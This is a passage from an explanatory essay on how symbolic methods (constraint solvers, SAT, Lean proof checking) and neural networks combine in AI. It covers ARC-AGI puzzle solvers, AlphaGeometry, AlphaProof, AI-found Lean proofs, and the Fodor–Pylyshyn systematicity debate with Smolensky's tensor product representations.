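Constraint programming grew out of AI research on machine vision. In *Thinking big*, Scallan (2026) interviewed Gene Freuder, one of its founders, who came across an early form of the method at MIT's AI laboratory in a project that included machine vision. Freuder uses Sudoku to explain the method. A problem has variables (the empty squares), values they can take (1 to 9) and constraints on which values can go together.

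A program can use constraints to rule out values before it guesses. Suppose a workshop has to cut, paint and pack a table in that order, in three one-hour slots at 9, 10 and 11. Painting can't be at 9, because cutting comes before it, or at 11, because packing comes after it. So cutting is at 9, painting at 10 and packing at 11. Larger problems also require guesses. In 1982 Freuder proved that if the links between variables form a tree, with no loops, a program that first filters values in this way never has to undo a guess. His result can be used to identify easy problems in advance, unlike the explanations of SAT solvers' speed.

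The method now handles preferences as well as strict requirements, and can search for a best solution as well as any solution. Google's free constraint solver, CP-SAT, has clause learning at its core. Freuder told Scallan that many applications use constraint programming without their users knowing, and mentioned hearing that French railways had scheduled their locomotives with it. He once thought the field should adopt the motto "constraint programming inside", after Intel's slogan. Such unnoticed use matters when measuring logic's decline, because a method can disappear from AI papers and stay in use as ordinary engineering. "Constraint" was among the words that fell most in Hao's count of AI abstracts.

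Since the 1990s Freuder has pursued what he calls the Holy Grail of computer science, which is for a person to state a problem and the computer to solve it without any programming. Constraint programming seemed a promising approach because its users describe what a solution must satisfy, not how to find one. In practice, somebody still had to know how to write a good description. With a bad one, he said, the solver might take the age of the universe. He thinks the goal is now "coming to pass" with chatbots.

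A language model that turns a plain request into constraints would remove much of that obstacle, which resembles the one Cyc faced in translating English into logic. Constraints on a timetable are easier to write down than common sense, and the solver guarantees that the timetable meets them, but it can't check whether they are the right ones. If the model leaves out the rule that a nurse needs a day off after a night shift, the solver may schedule a nurse to work that day.

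### Networks that guide solvers and agents that rewrite them

Neural networks are well suited to making a solver's guesses, because those guesses cannot affect whether its answer is correct. In 2025 Jan Tönshoff and Martin Grohe of RWTH Aachen University trained a network to process each problem once, before the solver starts, and give every variable a priority and a preferred value. The training rewarded choices that reduced the solver's work. On some kinds of problem the network more than halved the average solving time, and it also helped on larger problems than those it was trained on.

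Later in 2025 Cunxi Yu and colleagues at Nvidia used language models to rewrite the solvers' own code. In their system, SATLUTION, agents modified solvers from the 2024 SAT competition, which have tens of thousands of lines of code, ran them on test problems and kept the changes that helped. The evolved solvers beat the human-written winners of the 2025 competition. Code from a language model can contain mistakes, so the system also checked the solvers' answers. A claimed solution is easy to test against the clauses, and a solver that reports that no solution exists can write out its derivation for another program to check.

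Solvers can help statistical models in turn, and *Symbolic Logic meets Machine Learning* (Belle, 2020) surveys ways of using them for this. One is to compute probabilities in a Bayesian network by giving every combination of values a weight and adding up the weights of those that fit the evidence. In the earlier example, 10% of patients had an infection, and fever occurred in 90% of those patients and 20% of the others. "Infection and fever" has weight 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and "no infection and fever" has weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The probability of infection given fever is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%, as before. A large network has too many combinations to list, but SAT-solver techniques, including clause learning, let a program avoid going through them one at a time.

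Belle also describes researchers who translated a trained neural network into constraints and used an SMT solver to check its behaviour. An engineer could use this method to check that no slight change to a given picture alters the network's label for it. Solvers have fully checked only networks far smaller than today's language models. Other researchers changed the training to penalize a network for breaking a logical rule, such as the rule that an animal cannot be both a cat and a dog.

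### Puzzles with a hidden rule

In all these cases somebody supplied the rules. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to discover the rules. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. One puzzle might require mirroring a shape, and another filling every closed outline with the colour of the largest object.

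Chollet designed the puzzles to test how efficiently a system handles something new, rather than how much it already knows. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. No two puzzles share a rule, so nobody can write the rules into a program in advance. Each puzzle also gives only a handful of examples, which is very little for ordinary deep learning.

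Program search suits such puzzles. People write a library of basic operations (mirror, recolour, crop), and the computer tries combinations until one reproduces all the examples. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), programs of this kind did best in the first public contest, in 2020, and scores then improved only slowly for several years. The search is difficult because the number of combinations grows so quickly with program length. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 two-step programs and 10 billion five-step programs.

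*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the ARC benchmark. It removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules. People can still solve them, and *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) cites a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

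### AlexNot

Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network and called it AlexNot, after AlexNet. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, which means minimizing the length of the program plus the length of the corrections needed where its output is wrong.

The balance shifts as examples are added, as some invented figures show. Listing a 10 × 10 output grid square by square, with ten possible colours, takes about 332 bits. Suppose a simple program takes 30 bits and gets two squares wrong. Correcting each square takes about 10 bits, 6.6 to identify the square and 3.3 to give its colour, so the total is 50. A more complicated program takes 70 bits and gets everything right. With one example, the simple program is preferred, because the complicated one may fit only by accident. With three examples and the same errors in each, the simple program needs 30 + 60 = 90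 bits, while the complicated one still needs 70 and is now preferred. Shorter descriptions count as more probable, so the search can also rank many possible answers where a simpler method would return only one.

AlexNot finds short descriptions by evolutionary search, which keeps a collection of candidate programs, varies them and retains the best. With billions of possible programs, random variation alone would mostly produce useless ones, so hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search, using the same basic ideas that the puzzles assume. If every output is a mirror image of its input, for example, a matcher could propose mirroring straight away. The matchers play the same role as the policy network in AlphaGo, but they are written by people instead of learned.

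AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's 120 public puzzles, the equivalent of solving 16. The third-placed team in the 2025 contest had a similar score on hidden puzzles (12.64%). AlexNot used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. Case and Danger put this at over 5,000 times cheaper than the leading 2025 entries. A person can also read every program AlexNot finds and see why it gave an answer.

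They then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural program that had won in 2025, and the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 27.64% there, so AlexNot probably added about four percentage points, or five puzzles in 120. NVARC's score of 24.03% on the final hidden set isn't comparable because that set uses different puzzles. The gain is small but real evidence that the symbolic program solves some puzzles that the neural one misses.

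### How far the best systems are ahead

The rest of the field improved in 2026. In early December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, published that year's results, in which the best score by a commercial model was 37.6%, at $2.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles for the 2026 contest, the last to use ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed that target.

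| System | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | public |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | 24.03% | private |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | leaderboard (hidden) |
| Network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch | 35.69% | leaderboard (hidden) |
| Frieder's language-model agents | 87.22% | leaderboard (hidden) |
| Yi-Chia Chen, 2026 winner | 91.25% | private |

Scores on the hidden puzzles are better evidence, because anyone can study the public ones while writing a program. The gap is very large on both. Even the network with 76 million weights, only slightly larger than the original AlexNet, did better than AlexNot and NVARC together, so puzzles like these don't require a hand-written library of operations.

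Some of the strongest systems still search for programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes independent agents that each write and test a program to transform the grids. Another step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The agents run on an open language model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to fit the contest's limit of twelve hours on four graphics processors. Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices, not to any one component.

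Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a method closer to AlexNot's, except that a language model writes the variations on the evolving programs. The company reports that this improved cheap models' results two- to threefold, and that it reached 34% with open models and 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search procedure gave very different scores depending on which model proposed the programs. In Imbue's and Frieder's systems, each candidate rule is still an explicit program that the computer can run against the examples, but the knowledge of which programs to try comes from training, much as knowledge of which moves to try eventually did in chess and Go.

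### Problems that arrive as symbols

SAT problems and ARC-AGI tasks are already in symbolic form, so a program can skip the hardest part of many real tasks, which is turning raw data into symbols. A SAT problem is a list of clauses. An ARC grid is a table with one of ten colours in every square, with no shadows, blur or doubtful cases, and the examples show exactly which output is right. In the ImageNet contest, the difficulty was getting from pixels to anything like a symbol.

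Case and Danger also built a second version of their method, AlexNot-ODE, for sparse and noisy measurements from physics, the life sciences and business. It rediscovered known differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over time. This is a harder test of generality than coloured grids, because no candidate equation fits the measurements exactly. But people had already chosen and measured the quantities, so the program did not have to work out what to observe.

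They present AlexNot as a proof of concept and argue that more symbolic parts would make AI cheaper, easier to inspect and less concentrated in a few companies, but they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot's answers are cheap, which supports the point about cost, though only for the small share of puzzles it can solve. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help with the code and research, so their own work already combined the two approaches. For later versions, they plan to include ways for language models to turn parts of themselves into explicit programs.

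## Mathematical proof: neural networks propose, logic checks

Mathematics was one of the first subjects researchers tried logic-based AI on, and it is now where learned and logical programs work together most closely. In 2026 neural networks found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, and a logical program called a proof checker verified many of them. How much logic contributed depends on whether it helped find the proof, helped train the network, or only gave people a reason to believe the result.

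### Why blind search explodes

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which Simon presented at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 (Avigad, *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, 2025). The program proved theorems about "and", "or", "not" and "if" by working backward, as MYCIN later did. To prove B, it looked for a known statement of the form "if A then B" and made A its new goal. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

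In 1965 John Alan Robinson showed that a single rule, resolution, is enough to prove theorems in first-order logic. The rule takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its denial, drops both, and merges what remains. In the café rota, "not Ann, or Ben" and "Ann, or Fay" give "Ben, or Fay". To prove a theorem, the program adds the theorem's denial to the axioms and merges clauses until it reaches a contradiction. If the theorem follows from the axioms, an exhaustive search will eventually find a proof.

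"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose a prover starts with 10 statements, and every pair of statements yields one new one. There are 45 pairs, so it has 55 statements after the first round. It has 1,495 after the second, about 1.1 million after the third, and over 600 billion after the fourth. Many real pairs yield nothing, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If one pair in ten yields a new statement, the prover has about 840 statements after six rounds and over 60 million after eight.

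Researchers spent decades developing strategies for discarding useless clauses, with some success. In 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, after about eight days of search. Such results were rare because nobody could write a general test for which half-finished proofs were promising.

### What a proof checker does

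Checking a finished proof involves no search. The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Here is a small theorem with a three-line proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The top line is the statement. P and Q are any two propositions, h is the assumption that both are true, and the goal is "Q and P". The command `constructor` splits the goal into two, first Q and then P. The next line proves Q from the right half of h, and the last line proves P from the left half. If someone writes `h.left` in both places, Lean rejects the theorem because the first `h.left` is a proof of P where a proof of Q is required.

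These commands, called tactics, assemble a complete proof in a more basic form, which a fairly small program called the kernel checks. Lean treats a proposition as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. The proof of the theorem is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order, and the kernel checks that the result has the type "Q and P". The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever or whatever produced it, so an unreliable program can safely propose steps, just as it can safely make a SAT solver's guesses.

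The drawback was that volunteers had to build Mathlib, Lean's main library, by translating definitions and theorems into the language one at a time. This was knowledge engineering again, but Lean's kernel caught faulty proofs, while Cyc had no equivalent check on its assertions.

### AlphaGeometry's loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry joined a language model to a deduction engine for plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a triangle ABC in which AB equals AC, and the program has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine applies its rules to the given facts until they yield nothing new, without reaching the goal. The language model then proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides (AB and AC, BD and DC, and the shared side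 AD), so their angles match too, and the engine finishes the proof. On harder problems the two steps repeat until the engine succeeds or time runs out.

The engine can't propose D because its rules only relate points already in the figure. New points can go anywhere, so the possible additions are unlimited, and choosing a useful one takes something like a mathematician's intuition.

DeepMind trained the language model using the engine and no human proofs. It generated nearly a billion random figures, ran the engine on each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Sometimes the trace included a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, just as D isn't needed to state that two angles are equal. The process produced 100 million distinct theorems, 9% of which needed an added point in their proofs. The model learned to propose such points.

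Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Duan, Liang and colleagues later tried the same problems without a neural network (*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, 2025).

| System | Tested by | Solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, writing full proofs | Trinh and colleagues | 0 |
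| Geometric rules only | Trinh and colleagues | 7 |
| Engine (rules and algebra) | Trinh and colleagues | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4's suggested points | Trinh and colleagues | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | Trinh and colleagues | 18 |
| Engine with trained model (AlphaGeometry) | Trinh and colleagues | 25 |
| Faster engine | Duan and colleagues | 15 |
| Faster engine with random points | Duan and colleagues | 25 |
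| Faster engine with new heuristics | Duan and colleagues | 28 |

The first six rows strongly support the hybrid, because the trained model added 11 problems to the engine's 14, but the last three weaken that support. Random points did as well as the neural network when the engine was fast enough to try thousands of them. Duan and colleagues' engine averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 43 for AlphaGeometry's. Duan and colleagues' heuristics draw the figure using coordinates and look for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. On a harder set of 409 problems, with roughly equal numbers of attempts, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and the heuristics 64%.

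Their engine also had better rules, so the comparison does not isolate how much the neural network contributed. It does show that the 30 problems were a poor test of whether geometry needs a neural network. AlphaGeometry2, which improved both the neural network and the logic engine, solved all 30, and *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that it solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version.

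Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong. Its ninth step assumed that three points lay on one line, which no earlier step had established. They suspected a programming mistake. A bug in a symbolic engine can let an invalid step through, and AlphaGeometry had no separate kernel to check the finished proof.

### AlphaProof: learning from Lean's verdicts

DeepMind's AlphaProof worked inside Lean and learned much as AlphaZero had. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes proving as a game in which the position is the list of goals still to prove and each move is a tactic. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search explores the suggestions. When a tactic splits a goal, as `constructor` does, the program has to prove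 every part.

Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so the program favors short proofs. When a goal splits, only the branch with the most steps counts. The proof of the theorem about P and Q has three tactics but scores −2, losing one point for `constructor` and one for just one of the two branches. This rule encourages the program to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

A program can learn Go from a single starting position, but AlphaProof needed many problems to train on. People had written far too few in Lean, so DeepMind had a version of its Gemini language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language, often in several ways, which produced 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did not harm the training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove, and Lean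 could check either result correctly. Such errors would have mattered in Cyc, because its statements had to be true of the world.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on them before trying the original again. It solved 33% of past olympiad problems outside geometry with two minutes of computing on one of Google's AI chips, and 58% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem. It remained weak in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where it solved 20% of problems, compared with 76% in number theory.

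At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. With AlphaGeometry2's solution to the geometry problem, DeepMind's total was 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But experts had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

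### Gold medals without a checker

A year later, at the 2025 olympiad, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, as Chen notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Each had solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Their language models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit and without a proof checker. Human graders marked the work. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get full marks.

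Five months before the 2025 contest, Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University who helped build Lean's community, wrote that researchers disagreed about whether AI needed systems like Lean to become good at mathematics. He reported that many of them thought combining AI with such systems was the most promising route. The contest settled the question, at least for olympiad problems. Hubert and colleagues' article, published four months after the contest, still gave the earlier view that the olympiad was out of reach for language models.

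A learned system can also be trained without a checker. One common method compares its final answers with known ones, and another uses a second model to grade the steps. Both are less reliable than Lean, because a wrong argument can end in a right answer and a grader can miss a gap, but they work on problems nobody has formalised. DeepMind's and OpenAI's results suggest that a noisy training signal, combined with a great deal of human text and computing, was good enough.

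Working in Lean did not prevent strong results, though. The start-up Harmonic produced Lean proofs for five of the 2025 problems in the same month. In October 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, described AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

### What a Lean check covers

OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. The company soon withdrew three because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, as one would expect, though three cases are too few to prove much.

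The Xena blog, run by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, explains that the first check on such code is whether the Lean statement means what the paper's theorem means. Its post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could pass. A misstatement that happens to be easy to prove is more dangerous, because a valid proof then establishes something nobody cares about.

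For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

Some statements are themselves hard to read. Another company, Axiom, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those for the most exotic groups. Xena argues that by far the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them. Avigad and colleagues warned that a rushed effort to formalise all of mathematics could do lasting damage.

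### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude in about six weeks, starting from an analogy with an older proof of a related theorem. Claude supplied much of the technical invention, and towards the end its work went well beyond what Alpöge could follow. Alpöge published only the 17 million lines of Lean code because the written version was unreadable and more than 250,000 pages long.

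No referee could have read such a proof. Within a day, though, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

- The statement comes from Mathlib, where experts in number theory had already examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
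- Lean's kernel and several checkers written by other people in other programming languages accepted the proof.

The last of these matters because Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, and the same fault is unlikely to appear in several independently written kernels. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent kernel checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

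People therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three companies' models. It reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, so it is still far from a full account. Work on shortening the Lean code has gone much faster. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of check.

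Language models also removed most of the labour of writing Lean. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, far more than volunteers had ever written for one theorem. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can verify their own results. Lenat had hoped that language models would translate English into CycL in the same way. Mathematics was easier to translate because mathematicians already write sentences with one exact meaning, and Lean immediately rejects an invalid proof.

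### Where the logic made a difference

| Case | Finding the proof | Training signal | Grounds for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | The engine makes every deduction | The engine generated all the examples | The engine, which made one known error |
| AlphaProof | Lean carries out each step and rejects illegal ones | Lean's verdicts | Lean's kernel |
| 2025 gold-level models | None | None reported | Human graders |
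| Riemann hypothesis | Little before the argument went into Lean | Not published | Lean's kernel and independent checkers |

In these cases, logic contributed less and less to finding proofs but became indispensable for trusting them. This fits the view of Vityaev and Mantsivoda, who argue in *Don't Forget Imagination!* (2025) that researchers mistook logical inference for human reasoning, when it is a way of writing down and verifying results that people reached by intuition. They add that the decisive fault of the old logical systems was their inability to learn.

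That is too strong as a general rule. McCune's program found a proof that people had missed, a SAT solver settled the problem of colouring Pythagorean triples, and Duan and colleagues' program solved 28 olympiad problems without machine learning. In all three cases, the program could try candidates quickly and recognise a solution. The rule fits research mathematics better, where the useful idea is often a new concept that isn't in any fixed list of moves.

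### Which systems count as hybrids

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) present hybrids as the most promising path for AI. They reject the view that scaling is all AI needs and point to the persistent trouble large networks have with reliable reasoning. They expect hybrids to help most where people need structured knowledge, explanations and trustworthiness.

The evidence from mathematics supports part of this. Neural networks reached gold-medal standard without any logical tool, so they did not need one to reason well over several pages. For the Riemann hypothesis, trust came from the symbolic half, as Belle and Marcus would expect. But they list explainability and trustworthiness together as benefits of hybrids, and the 17 million verified lines provide trust with almost no explanation.

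"Hybrid" can also mean many things, and Belle and Marcus themselves call the field a "broad church". In a 2020 lecture the American computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted the possibilities into six kinds:

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| An ordinary network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | A language model that writes a proof in English |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, AlphaProof |
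| A network and a symbolic program pass results back and forth | AlphaGeometry |
| Symbolic knowledge goes into the network's training data | A network trained on equations that a program has solved |
| Logical rules determine the structure of a network | A network built to mirror a tree of if-then rules |
| A network calls a symbolic reasoner while it works | A chatbot that runs Lean |

AlphaGo is Kautz's own example, while AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry came later. A system can fit several rows. AlphaGeometry's training data, for example, also came from its engine. The first row is awkward because words are symbols, which makes every language model a hybrid. The claim that hybrids will succeed can then hardly be wrong. Belle and Marcus need a narrower definition of "hybrid" for their forecast to differ from that of someone who believes in scaling.

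Supporters of scaling have a good argument that the chatbot in the last row is a learned system using a tool, just as an accountant with a calculator is still a person doing accounts. When the chatbot runs Lean, the network decides when to call it, writes the statement, chooses the tactics and interprets the errors. People wrote the kernel, but they did not write down any of the mathematical judgement.

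Removing a component and measuring what is lost is a fairer test than counting components. AlphaGo Zero lost over 2,000 Elo points without search. Without its symbolic engine, AlphaGeometry's language model could have proposed points but not proved anything. The 2025 gold-level models had no symbolic component to remove. Without Lean, Claude and Alpöge might still have found the argument for the Riemann proof, but nobody would have had reason to believe its quarter of a million pages. That loss would have been as serious as the loss of search in Go, even though Lean did little to find the idea.

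### From engine to interface

Jun Sun, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, thinks this change of role is general. In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) starts from the premise that every computational model simplifies reality and that explicit symbolic reasoning makes up for what the simplification leaves out. A system with a richer model therefore needs less of this reasoning. Programmers had to rely on logic when early computers could hold only crude models, but large networks hold much richer ones.

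Sun's example is a traffic light. A driver can't track the speed and intentions of everyone at a junction, so the light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green, and drivers follow a simple rule. Driverless cars that exchange data and predict each other's paths could cross safely without the light, but pedestrians would still need it because they can't inspect what the cars have computed. Sun concludes that symbols are moving out of the machine's own reasoning and becoming the means by which people specify, check and regulate what machines do. He writes that "Symbols are interfaces", though he doesn't mean this literally and expects machines to keep using symbols where they save computing.

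The Riemann proof fits this well. Mathematicians read a short statement in Mathlib and the results from several checkers, and could ignore the 17 million lines in between. The history of translation and image recognition also fits, since learned models replaced both hand-written rules and much of the reasoning that used them.

Sun's premise works less well for finding proofs. Axioms and rules of inference already provide everything a proof needs, so a richer model has no missing information to supply, and somebody still has to find the steps. The models that won gold in 2025 also reasoned more explicitly than earlier networks, working through long chains of reasoning in words before they answered. Sun could answer that reasoning in words is not the logic he has in mind, and whether that distinction holds depends partly on what happens inside the networks. He also measures nothing, so his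 trade-off between rich models and reasoning is a plausible reading of history, not an established law. AlphaProof is a further exception, because its network learned what to try next from Lean's verdicts. That use of logic belongs neither to the finished engine nor to the interface with people.

Avigad had already objected to the idea that mathematics will mainly serve as a language for talking to AI. He imagines a mayor who asks a chatbot to design a bridge. The town needs precise specifications to instruct the builders and check the result, much as Sun says. But the council must first decide what it wants, using measurements and projections to weigh the cost against traffic forecasts, footpaths, the environment and the interests of residents on either bank. Avigad argues that people reason with these symbols to settle their own aims, and would still need them if every machine understood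 ordinary speech perfectly.

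## Whether neural networks can hold symbols

People use symbols on paper, as Avigad's mayor and council do, but there is dispute over whether they also think in symbols and whether a neural network could. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thinking requires symbols in the head, and that the mind therefore can't be a neural network, except perhaps one that merely runs a symbol system. Their subject was the human mind rather than useful machines, but their argument became the main case that the two approaches to AI are opposed in principle.

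### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and contrasted native speakers, who always have it, with people who learn a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each phrase is learned separately.

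Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that sentences are built from parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase in that order, then a speaker who knows the pattern and the words can form both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the same is true of thought. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must also be made of the same parts. They expected this to hold for animals too, and were prepared to bet that no animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not one of a triangle larger than a square.

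Fodor and Pylyshyn described the networks of the 1980s as having no such parts. One unit might stand for "A and B" and another for "A", and training might strengthen the link between them because the two often occurred together. That link would let the network infer A from "A and B", but it wouldn't help it infer C from "C and D". A logic program has a single rule that covers all statements of this form, just as `h.left` works in Lean whatever P and Q are.

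Fodor and Pylyshyn knew that a network could be wired to behave like a symbol system, but they said it would only show how a brain might run the symbols, much as a circuit diagram shows how a chip runs a program. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma, in which a network theory of the mind either fails to explain systematicity or offers no alternative to symbols.

Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, which weakens the argument. A programmer can write a grammar with one list of nouns for subjects and another for objects, and put "John" only in the first. That program manipulates symbols, but it accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa made this point in the 1990s. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation works only if the symbol system also has the right categories, and they did not explain why it must. Other critics replied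 that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, or that specially designed networks could be more systematic. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several such networks and reports that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

### Smolensky's reply: multiply, then add

Paul Smolensky, then a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, wanted to show how a network could hold structured combinations without a separate unit for each one. His method, the tensor product representation, describes a structure as a set of fillers (such as words), each bound to a role (such as subject). He introduced it in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* and developed it fully two years later.

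A network represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Adding up the vectors of a sentence's words loses their order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. Smolensky solved this by giving each role, such as subject or object, a vector too, multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's, and only then adding the results.

Suppose cats is (1, 2), dogs is (3, 1), subject is (1, 1) and object is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb for now, the calculation is:

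| Sentence | Subject word × subject role | Object word × object role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sums differ, and each word can be recovered from them. Multiplying each successive pair of numbers in the first sentence's sum by the subject role, adding the products, and halving the result gives the subject. The pair (4, −2) gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and the pair (3, 1) gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the subject is (1, 2), which is cats. Using the object role gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the object is (3, 1), which is dogs.

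The verb needs its own role, but role vectors of two numbers can't keep three roles separate. If the verb's role is (1, 0), it is exactly halfway between subject and object, so recovering either one also picks up part of the verb. With chase as (2, 0), the sum for the first sentence becomes (6, −2, 3, 1) and the subject comes out as (2, 2), which is neither animal. Smolensky proved that recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a mixture of the others. Three-number roles such as (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) satisfy this, and the sentence then takes six numbers. If a network has too many roles for its size, its answers gradually become less accurate.

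The method also needs fewer units. A network with a dedicated unit for each of 50,000 words in each of 20 positions needs a million, while a tensor product with 100 numbers per word and 20 per position needs 2,000. Because "cats" has the same vector wherever it occurs, a system that can represent one sentence about cats and dogs has everything it needs to represent the other.

Smolensky wrote in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He thought networks that merely ran a symbol system might be faster and tolerate hardware faults, but "they will be just as brittle". He wanted networks to hold symbolic structures and process them as networks usually do, by weighing many soft constraints at once.

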